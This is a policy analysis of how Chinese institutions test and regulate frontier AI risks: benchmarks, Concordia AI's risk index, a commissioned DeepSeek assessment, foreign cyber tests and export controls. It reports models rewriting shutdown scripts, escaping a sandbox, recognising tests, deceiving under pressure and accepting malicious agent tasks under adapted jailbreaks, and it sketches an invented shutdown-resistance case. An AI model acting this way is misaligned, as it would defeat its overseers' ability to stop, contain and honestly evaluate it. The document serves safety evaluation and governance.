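Companies also have commercial reasons to take these measures. An agent that cheats on its programming tasks is a bad product, and a model known for hacking hospitals would invite regulation. These motives don't make the measures less useful, but they suggest which risks companies will neglect. Companies have moved first on cyberattack, where the damage is visible and customers care. They have less commercial reason to check whether a model hides its abilities from testers, because such a model might not embarrass its developer until it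 is too late.

Concordia AI helped produce much of this evidence. It publishes AI Safety in China, helped write both frameworks and worked with Z.ai on the second. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, describes Concordia as well connected and warns against being mesmerised by the regulations and promises Concordia amplifies. The group prefers to judge China by its unresolved safety failures. That is a sensible test for the companies too, although outsiders can apply it only to failures they hear about. The evidence for the GLM-5.3 delay is fairly strong because Axios reported it independently, but the accounts of changes at Moonshot and ByteDance still need details from the companies.

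## How Chinese institutions test models for frontier risks

Independent tests can reveal some of what companies leave out of their announcements. TC260 would need such tests before writing a standard on deception or loss of control, because assessors have to know which tests to run and which results count as failures. Several Chinese institutions test for these risks or plan to. CAICT runs a state benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and another institute under MIIT is building one. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models as part of its research. Concordia AI monitors models from around the world and has tested one model for a fee.

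### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China called the new version the most comprehensive overhaul yet. It covers frontier risks, but CAICT has published results for far fewer subjects than the benchmark lists.

| What the benchmark covers | Added | Recent published results |
|---|---|---|
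| Content, resistance to attack, and safety in applications | 2024 | In 2025, only hallucinations (invented facts) and the security of coding models |
| Frontier risks: self-awareness, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields | 2026 | None in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport | 2026 | None in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Agents and agent platforms | 2026 | First quarter of 2026: agents that run on users' devices |

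The subjects CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the list. Some of the frontier categories may not be ready to test. In a November 2025 report, for example, CAICT illustrated self-awareness with AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. That is weak evidence of self-awareness, since two programs might use a private code because it is shorter.

The device agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might decline to write a threat but follow an instruction to empty someone's bank account. This is roughly what one would expect, since developers have had to pass content tests since 2023 and no filing test covers an agent's actions.

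CAICT's most detailed recent results are on coding models. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. AI Safety in China gives the main figures:

- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
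- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". As a group, the models were rated high risk for writing code from a description, but medium risk overall. The lower-risk results on explaining code may have pulled the overall rating down. If so, the overall rating is a poor guide for regulators, because a criminal would use only the most dangerous function.

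CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital choosing a model can't tell which ones did badly, and the developers of those models face little public pressure to fix them.

In the same November report, CAICT wrote that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It added the frontier categories less than three months later, which suggests it saw this as a gap. But it had also ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority, which may be why results on other subjects came first.

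### A second benchmark from the same ministry

In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own benchmark and invited companies and experts to help (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The notice came out on 13 July and applications were due the next day, so firms that hadn't already heard about the project had little chance to join.

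The centre plans to test generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its methods include fuzzing, or feeding a model many altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail. It will use human reviewers as well as automated tests. It aims to find hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

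The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard on generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five groups, so the centre is probably using that list. If so, the benchmark will have no category for weapons, deceptive models or loss of control. The term "value alignment" probably has less to do with misalignment than it sounds, because the list's largest group of political risks concerns "socialist core values".

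There is no sign that the new benchmark will replace CAICT's or that the two institutes are building it together. Both benchmarks cover content and resistance to attack, but only CAICT's covers frontier risks. The centre argued that current frameworks don't meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standardised platform to support compliance. If companies use the new benchmark to show compliance, CAICT's frontier categories could continue to be used only for research.

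### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than either institute in testing for misaligned behaviour. Its tests for scheming cover both dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging. Its technical reports also name the models tested, so other researchers can check the results.

In its February 2026 round, the laboratory found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training data was contaminated. The national standard on generative AI accepts a training dataset if human checkers find 96% of the sample acceptable, so a dataset with 4% bad material could pass and still fall within that range. The comparison is loose because the standard counts illegal and discriminatory content, while the laboratory was studying false data. Still, a limit chosen for content control may be too generous for preventing deception.

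The laboratory also studied whether agents that add to their own memories and tools behave worse over time. A test before release would not detect this, because the agent changes afterwards. The researchers observed agents in real online communities too, including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

To test cyberattack skills, the laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, which requires a model to move through several machines, combine flaws and get past real defences. In tests of seven frontier models in 2025, some exploited a single flaw, but they did much worse against networks of several machines. None got past a defence such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that models didn't yet pose a significant real-world threat. The laboratory had added 17 complex scenarios by February 2026, and that conclusion was out of date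 by the summer, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. A cyber test in a standard would need updating far more often than every five years, the usual interval between reviews.

The laboratory is also unusual because it trains its own models while testing those of its competitors, and its director chairs WG9. Its tests can therefore easily become part of a standard, but competitors could reasonably ask for another institution to run them.

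Drafters could also draw on academic work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of frontier risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *CRiskEval* (Shi and Xiong, 2025) is a Chinese-language dataset for measuring tendencies such as acquiring resources and coordinating with others for malicious ends. Chinese test questions are useful because a model's safeguards may work better in one language than in another.

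### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, according to Tse and colleagues, and it also offers consulting. In late 2025 it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia compares model families by name.

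In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score from a set of benchmarks. For cyberattack, one capability benchmark tests knowledge, another the ability to exploit flaws, and a third the ability to solve hacking puzzles. Safety measures include how often a model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

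Concordia's launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, gives no formula. A simple one that behaves this way is capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100. The table applies it to an imaginary model with invented safety scores and the best score on each of the three cyber benchmarks. At launch, the best benchmark scores were 88.0, 91.7 and 40.0, an average of 73.2. A year earlier, they were 68.9, 55.4 and 25.0, an average of 49.8.

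| Imaginary model | Capability | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores a year before launch | 49.8 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Best scores at launch | 73.2 | 80 | 14.6 |
| Best scores at launch, with better safeguards | 73.2 | 90 | 7.3 |
| Best scores at launch, after a user removes the safeguards | 73.2 | 0 | 73.2 |

The gain in capability raises the index by 47%, but better safeguards would more than offset that increase. The highest cyber index on Concordia's platform rose by 31% over that year. The last row shows that a low index means little for an open-weight model.

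The formula can also give very different models the same score. A weak model with few safeguards (capability 40, safety 60) and a strong model with good ones (80 and 80) both score 16. A regulator would want to tell them apart, because a new jailbreak could suddenly make the strong model much more dangerous.

At launch, Concordia found that the highest indices had also risen in the other areas over the previous year, by 17% for chemical risks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell on the three kinds of misuse, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks. Models that reason step by step were more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and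 safety scores.

Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, which is plausible because a model that lies about its actions would be harder to control. On MASK, a benchmark for honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. These scores are indirect evidence of loss-of-control risk, because a chatbot can lie to please a user without resisting shutdown.

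In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's first-quarter results showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. Differences in difficulty and incentives probably contributed to the gap. Developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but they have no equally simple way to stop it from deceiving its testers. They also have commercial and legal reasons to reduce misuse, whereas no Chinese regulator requires them to try to prevent deception.

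Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. Its update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17–50% in the launch report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The models had become more capable, but any new benchmarks or change of formula in version 2.0 could also have raised the indices. Anyone who wanted to regulate by the index would need scores for the older models under the new method. The threshold also depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it doesn't mark a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models.

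### The test that DeepSeek paid for

In November 2026 Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a much more detailed study of a single model. According to the report, DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia used the model through an API, without seeing its inner workings. It ran the tests with and without guardrails, the filters around a model, and compared the results with those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's previous version.

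The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It had limited ability to copy or improve itself.

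The model did worse on shutdown. It rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. TC260 describes this behaviour in version 3.0 of its framework, and DeepSeek is one of the organisations that drafted the national standard on generative AI.

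Concordia advises caution about the 40% figure because the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, which could bias the result in either direction. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the scenario as a game and do what the story seems to require.

The model's safeguards also weakened when Concordia kept adapting its jailbreaks, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points. A company that runs the downloaded weights has to build its own guardrails, so the results without guardrails may describe its product better.

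Concordia has business relationships with companies it tests. DeepSeek paid it, and it was writing a framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. The terms of the DeepSeek contract address the most obvious conflict, and the shutdown result is unfavorable to DeepSeek. But a tester that depends on commissions still has a reason to please future clients. If a standard required outside tests, the regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the tester and having the developer pay a fixed fee.

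### GLM-5.2 in foreign tests

Foreign governments have also tested Chinese models, which provides a partial check on the Chinese results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two methods to measure the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks of varying difficulty. A technically trained novice could solve 18 of them, while the hardest 8 needed an expert. Each model got five attempts per task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

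The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company. But AISI did little to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

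The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, used different tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6. An American agency has some interest in finding that a Chinese model is behind, but the agreement with AISI makes bias a less likely explanation.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw. CAICT had found a similar pattern in device agents, which avoided harmful content but accepted harmful tasks. GLM-5.2 would therefore score well on a test made up only of questions, and the test would miss the more serious problem. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

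The foreign results are consistent with Concordia's on DeepSeek's models. AISI found an earlier DeepSeek V4-Pro weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2, and Concordia ranked that DeepSeek model's successor below the best open models. Neither AISI nor CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for deception or shutdown, so their results can't be used to check the Chinese results on those.

A low hacking score also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within the limits its testers set. In July, American and British testers found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing, on any of 41 tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Yet a month later, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at AISI.

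### What a clause in a standard would need

Two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get nearly the same result, but at present they often wouldn't. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On a well-known programming benchmark, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers, probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets. A standard would have to specify all of these settings, along with the exact version of the model and the number of attempts. Laboratories would also need to use the same settings for their results to be recognized internationally, an idea that WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, has suggested exploring.

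Chance also affects results more when testers run an agent task only 100 times than it does in the filing test of 1,000 outputs. If the standard allowed a model to tamper with its shutdown script in at most 10 of those 100 runs, a model with a true rate of 12%, like DeepSeek's with guardrails, would pass about a third of the time. The standard would therefore need to require more runs.

Computing costs for some of these tests are low. At advertised prices, one full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experts have to build the simulated network first, which costs far more, but many developers could then share it.

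Setting the pass mark is harder. For behaviour such as disabling a shutdown script, the drafters could start from a limit of zero and argue about how many exceptions to allow. But a model that is good at finding software flaws is also useful to the people who repair them, so a maximum score for that capability would ban the best defensive tools. It would make more sense to attach duties to a high score, such as tests with the safeguards removed, or a delay before publishing the weights like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. The laboratory's red lines work in a similar way, but the drafters would have to turn them into numbers.

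The most serious obstacle to testing is that models can recognise tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the scientific report of the same name, lists this among the critical findings because it makes tests less reliable. To address the problem, Concordia searched its logs for signs that the model knew it was being tested or had looked for shortcuts. A standard could require that search and add a third verdict besides pass and fail. If a model behaved well but recognised the test in half of the runs, the assessor would record the result as inconclusive, and the developer would have to pay for a more realistic test. The search would miss a model that recognised the test without leaving a trace in the logs.

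The last problem is keeping tests secret. A published list of questions about making pathogens could help people who want to make them, and developers could train their models on any published test. CAISI's results suggest how much such training might raise scores. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public programming benchmark, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On a private one, it scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0%. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so training on published questions may explain only part of why GLM-5.2 fell further behind on the private one.

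In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the American company Gray Swan publishes its methods and the results for each named model but keeps the test items private. A Chinese standard could likewise state the method, the number of tasks and the pass mark, and leave the tasks themselves with a few approved laboratories.

But secret questions make it harder for a company to understand or challenge a result, as the Hangzhou firm's failed filing test showed. A developer that fails a secret test should at least learn which kind of task it failed and be able to ask a second laboratory to repeat the test with different questions.

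## How to judge whether the rules reach misalignment and dangerous capabilities

Even a good test changes little unless a rule makes developers run it and act on the result. Five questions help to judge how far a Chinese instrument does this for a particular risk:

1. Does it name the risk?
2. Does it bind anyone, either by law or because a regulator checks it before granting an approval?
3. Does it prescribe a test?
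4. Does it set a pass mark?
5. Does anything happen to a developer that fails?

Sometimes the answers are spread over several documents, so the table treats closely linked documents as one instrument. For content control, for example, the interim measures on generative AI create the duty, GB/T 45654-2025 lists the risks and sets the 90% pass mark, and the filing procedure provides the consequence, because a public chatbot can't launch without a filing number. "All five" means the answer to every question is yes.

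| Instrument | Content control | Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, filing and GB/T 45654-2025 | All five | No mention in the list of risks; an assessor might fail dangerous text as harm to health | No mention, except for backdoors, which need regular checks but have no pass mark |
| Labelling measures and GB 45438-2025 | All five, for unlabelled AI content | Outside their subject | Outside their subject |
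| Algorithm filing (2022) | Binding, with penalties; no numerical test | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | No specific risk | No specific risk | No specific risk |
| Mandatory standard on agents (not yet public) | Will bind; tests unknown | Will bind; covers hijacked agents and unsafe tools; tests unknown | Will bind; may cover "intent deviation"; tests unknown |
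| Export controls (draft, October 2026) | Outside their subject | Will bind; cover malicious code and the discovery of software flaws; no safety test announced | Human control is a stated aim; no safety test announced |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Not their main subject | Mention manipulation and system flaws; no test | Mention "operational loss of control"; no test |
| Emergency response guide (2025) | Mentions and grades incidents; voluntary | Mentions hacking advice and cyberattack; voluntary | No mention |
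| Governance Framework 3.0 | Mention only | Mention only | Mention only |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Has tests; voluntary | Has tests; voluntary | Has a category, but no results in early 2026; voluntary |
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Outside its subject, apart from mass persuasion | Has tests and red lines; voluntary | Has tests and red lines; voluntary |

Content control is the only risk with five yeses, and it has them twice. Most of the parts of a rule on misalignment exist, but in separate documents. TC260 has described models that resist shutdown, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tests and red lines, and the standard on agents will bind companies. But no regulator has yet required a developer to run any of those tests. The CAC could add a shutdown test to the filing requirements, which would probably be quicker than waiting for a new law.

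### A model that passes every content test but resists shutdown

Suppose a developer's new model gives acceptable answers to 97% of the questions in the output test and passes both refusal tests. In a laboratory evaluation, testers give it a long programming task and, halfway through, order it to stop. In 30 of 100 runs, it rewrites the shutdown script and keeps working. These numbers are invented but fall within the range Concordia AI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

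No rule clearly requires the developer to report this. The filing self-assessment has no requirement about shutdown, and TC260's voluntary emergency guide has no class for an agent's own behaviour. The ordinary rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents might apply if the model had broken out of the laboratory and into another company's network, but here it only failed to follow its testers' instructions.

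Regulators are also unlikely to find out by themselves. The Straits Times points out that China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards do allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. The CAC would probably hear about the result only if the developer, the laboratory or an employee told it.

The developer wouldn't have to delay the release either. Its chatbot has met the filing requirements, and officials who question it through a test account wouldn't see the behaviour. If they heard about it, they could keep asking questions, since the procedure has no legal deadline. That gives the CAC some informal power to delay a launch, but a developer can't know in advance what result would lead officials to do so.

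The mandatory standard on agents could change this for public products, perhaps from 2029. Even then, a product might pass without any change to the model. If the emergency switch runs on a separate system that the agent can't reach, the switch will work even if the model tries to avoid it. This would make the product safer, but the developer could still sell a model that tries to resist shutdown.

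Internal use is the least regulated. The measures on generative AI exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so the developer could keep using this one to write its own code. The closest thing to a restriction is China's ethics review for science and technology. According to AI Safety in China, the final 2023 rules for this review require it during research and development for certain AI applications. If the project is covered, an ethics committee could treat the shutdown result as a new risk and ask for changes. But the institution's own committee generally reviews the project first, and its members may not want to stop their employer's most important project.

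A regulator could cite the May 2026 guidelines on agents when asking what the developer did after the evaluation. But the guidelines call only for improvement, so the developer could answer that it was already making improvements.

A lawsuit is a more serious threat. If the model later ignored a customer's order to stop and deleted the customer's records, the evaluation would be strong evidence that the developer should have foreseen the problem. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion, judges would also consider what the developer had done to prevent the harm. The risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to fix the model, but it could also discourage testing, because a company that never ran the evaluation would have no damaging record to produce.

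### What the scholars' draft laws would add

Two groups of legal scholars want a general AI law to cover such cases. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), has repeatedly updated its "AI Model Law". The other, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published its own draft in 2024. AI Safety in China reported that both groups published new material on extreme risks in spring 2026.

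The CASS group outlined ten core changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One deals with the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It would require developers to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises that loss of control or cascading failures might trigger. Another would extend these duties to agents.

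The CUPL scholars published a list of research topics rather than new clauses. They argue that risks, including misuse and loss of control, become "systemic and extreme" as AI grows more capable. They want the law to provide for frontier safety standards, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

In the shutdown case, the CASS duties would be a clear advance, because the developer would have to assess the behaviour and do something about it. The outline doesn't settle whether the developer would also have to tell a regulator or stop using the model. It also has no test or pass mark, so TC260 or another committee would still need to write them.

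According to AI Safety in China, an earlier expert draft added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews. With that protection, an engineer who knew about the 30 failed shutdowns could report them with less fear of losing their job, which would partly make up for the lack of outside monitors.

It is uncertain how much these drafts will influence the government. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academic debates on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy. Officials have since promised comprehensive legislation again, and AI Safety in China thinks any national law is now more likely to cover extreme risks.

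Lawmakers could also put such a clause somewhere other than a single AI law. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one expert draft, argued in 2025 that China's approach was evolving rather than stalling, and that lawmakers could build AI into other statutes. AI Safety in China gives the Road Traffic Safety Law as one of Zhang's examples. That law would work for self-driving cars, but it is harder to think of an existing statute where a clause covering a general-purpose model in a laboratory would fit.

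### Open-weight release and the export controls

The gap for open-weight releases is the hardest to close, because publishing weights arguably triggers neither the filing duty nor the standard on agents. In the shutdown case, the developer could publish the model's weights the day after the evaluation.

China also has strong reasons not to restrict these releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open models attract investors, talent and goodwill, and that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next models. The government benefits too, because cheap, capable models challenge expensive American ones. Beijing did not have to give up such advantages when it imposed content rules on chatbots.

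Some observers still expected restrictions. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that China might balance the risks and benefits through "tiered governance" (分级管理). In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. But laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference told Graylin that the government was not pressuring them to close their weights.

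The Ministry of Commerce published the controls in draft on 16 October 2026, in a notice issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

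The export ban covers technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban also covers the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Technology for finding software flaws with AI is only restricted, so exporters need a licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions also cover models with more than two trillion parameters.

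The draft sets stricter rules for some ways a restricted model can leave the country than for others. The table follows a commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation from the day of the notice.

| How the model goes abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an API, website or app, or in a lightweight version on a device | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
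| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| A company installs it on other servers abroad | Within the controls, normally without the automatic licence |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

This order is partly backwards for safety. A developer that installs its model for one hospital in Singapore may need an ordinary licence, even though it knows the customer and can ask the hospital to apply a fix. The developer gets an automatic licence if it publishes the same weights to everyone, including criminals. The arrangement makes more sense as trade policy, because it lets China control private transfers of unpublished technology while its companies keep the benefits of open release.

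The spokesperson did give safety reasons, saying that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure or defence systems and that the ministry wants AI to stay under human control. If officials interpret the ban on malicious code technology broadly, it could become China's first hard limit on a model's dangerous capability. A model such as GLM-5.3 would be a difficult case because it can both find and exploit flaws, and the rules for the two abilities differ.

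The threshold of two trillion parameters is easier to apply, but it measures size rather than danger. A smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a very large one that mostly writes advertisements. Neither threshold would detect a model that resists shutdown.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The notice also created a temporary registration requirement, which applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register a listed technology in the commerce ministry's online system before exporting it. The ministry mainly asks who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is worth. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

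DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure by 22 October, six days after the notice. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) attributes the news to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers open release and overseas licensing for some recent models and some unreleased ones.

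There is no sign that either registration involved a safety review. The notice doesn't mention one, and officials couldn't learn from the information it requires whether a model can write attack code or resists shutdown. Six days would also be very little time to test several models properly. The companies may have done their own tests, but registration doesn't depend on them.

People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the registrations, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes. The registrations changed the legal position of companies that publish or license models abroad. A start-up founder told 财联社 that companies had previously had to judge the limits for themselves and had often been cautious. Yuyuan Tantian said they could continue their commercial work "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export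 controls for overseas use* (2026). Concordia AI likewise called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its AI Safety in China newsletter.

The procedure could still become useful for safety. For the first time, an official system records some open-weight releases before they happen. If the ministries added a question about dangerous capabilities, or made the automatic licence depend on a test with the safeguards removed, they would have a checkpoint that the CAC's filing lacks. But they would have to give up some of the speed that attracts companies to the system.

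### What the regime is for

Observers disagree about whether China is likely to take such steps. Some think the regulatory regime exists mainly for censorship, while others think it could also be used to address frontier risks. They also disagree about whether TC260's language on loss of control is mere signalling or an early stage of binding rules. Readers can check all four views against what happened to earlier documents.

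| Earlier text | What became of it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance's recommendations and pledge (2019–2020) | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | About two years |
| Labelling duty in the deep synthesis provisions (2022) | Detailed mandatory standard, September 2025 | Under three years |
| Content tests in TC260-003 (March 2024) | Recommended national standard that supports filing, November 2025 | 20 months |
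| Passage on deception, self-copying and weapons in TC260-003 (March 2024) | Dropped from the national standard | |
| Reference to alignment in a standards document (2023) | No binding test | Three years so far |
| Loss of control in framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Guidelines on agents, May 2026; perhaps part of a mandatory standard from 2029 | Over four years |
| Weapons knowledge in framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Not among WG9's priorities for 2026 | Over a year so far |

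The reference to alignment comes from *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which treated it as a sign of growing attention to frontier capabilities. Most Chinese AI safety standards at the time dealt with security and robustness.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes China's AI regulation as strict but focused on protecting the Party's control of information. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators similarly said that "safety" in practice meant security and information control, with comparatively little attention to weapons. Tests of Chinese models also support this view. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from the American testing centre CAISI for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. DeepSeek runs a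 public chatbot, so it knows how to train a model to pass China's content tests, but those tests evidently gave it little reason to prevent this kind of misuse.

The censorship view is largely right about what China tests today, but it explains less of regulators' newer work. The most important mandatory standard now in preparation includes limits on an agent's permissions and an emergency shutdown, which have little to do with political speech. The Lawfare article itself predicts that regulators will eventually restrict the release of very capable models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Party. A government that cares mainly about its own security could still have good reasons to regulate models that can aid cyberattacks.

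People who expect the regulatory system to help with frontier risks can point to the filing procedure, which another Lawfare article calls a "survival condition" for companies because they need it to reach the market. The CAC has also been able to extend filing from recommendation algorithms to AI-generated media and then to chatbots within a year and a half. But each extension added a new kind of product, and content remained a central concern. Testing for misalignment would require officials to watch agents at work for hours, with help from institutions such as CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory.

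TC260 dropped the passage on deception and weapons from its national standard, which supports the signalling view. AI Safety in China (2025) reported early that year that China's plans for technical standards included frontier risks, but companies still have no binding test for them. Framework 3.0 came out ten days before the expected date of a summit between Xi and Trump, but this is weak evidence of signalling because TC260 has released a new version every September. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would also have little need for a mandatory standard on agents, which will impose costs on its own companies.

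If the frontier language is instead an early stage of regulation, rules should follow within a few years. That seems to be happening for agents, though slowly. For weapons and deceptive models, nothing has happened yet to show whether the language is early regulation or signalling. The texts that became binding mostly concerned things officials already wanted to control and could inspect fairly easily.

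The public draft of the standard on agents will be the best evidence so far. If it requires not only an emergency switch but also tests that interrupt an unfinished task, with a maximum number of failures, TC260's warnings about loss of control will be starting to become rules.

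## Where international technical dialogue could attach

Foreign experts have several ways to propose that the agent standard include a test that interrupts an unfinished task. TC260 has authority over the text but admits only organisations registered in China, which rules out foreign governments. Governments can take part in other channels, but these have little influence over Chinese standards.

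The table compares five channels. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese research institutions. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China is founding in Shanghai.

| Channel | Chinese side | Authority over Chinese standards | What could be exchanged | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | State institutes, companies and the CAC | Direct | Draft clauses, test methods, test data | Membership rules |
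| ISO/IEC committee on AI | SAC, the standards institute CESI, large companies | Indirect, when China adopts an international standard | Terms, risk management, test methods | Slow, and its standards are voluntary |
| CnAISDA | Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others | None itself, but some members have it | Research and test methods | Unclear mandate |
| WAICO | Probably diplomats | None so far | Terms, training for testers | The United States is unlikely to join |
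| US–China AI Dialogue | Probably trade officials and diplomats | None visible | Incident warnings, political backing for technical work | No public agenda or named technical staff |

### TC260 and mutual recognition

SESEC lists the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm among WG9's members. Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud businesses, so they can tell the drafters how quickly an operator can stop a hosted agent. SESEC's incomplete list doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest American models.

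Because members can join drafting groups, a subsidiary could bring a foreign laboratory's shutdown test to the group as its own proposal. A foreign safety institute would have to find a member willing to do this or wait for the public draft. European organisations can also go through SESEC, which the European Commission helps fund and which attended some of WG9's spring meetings.

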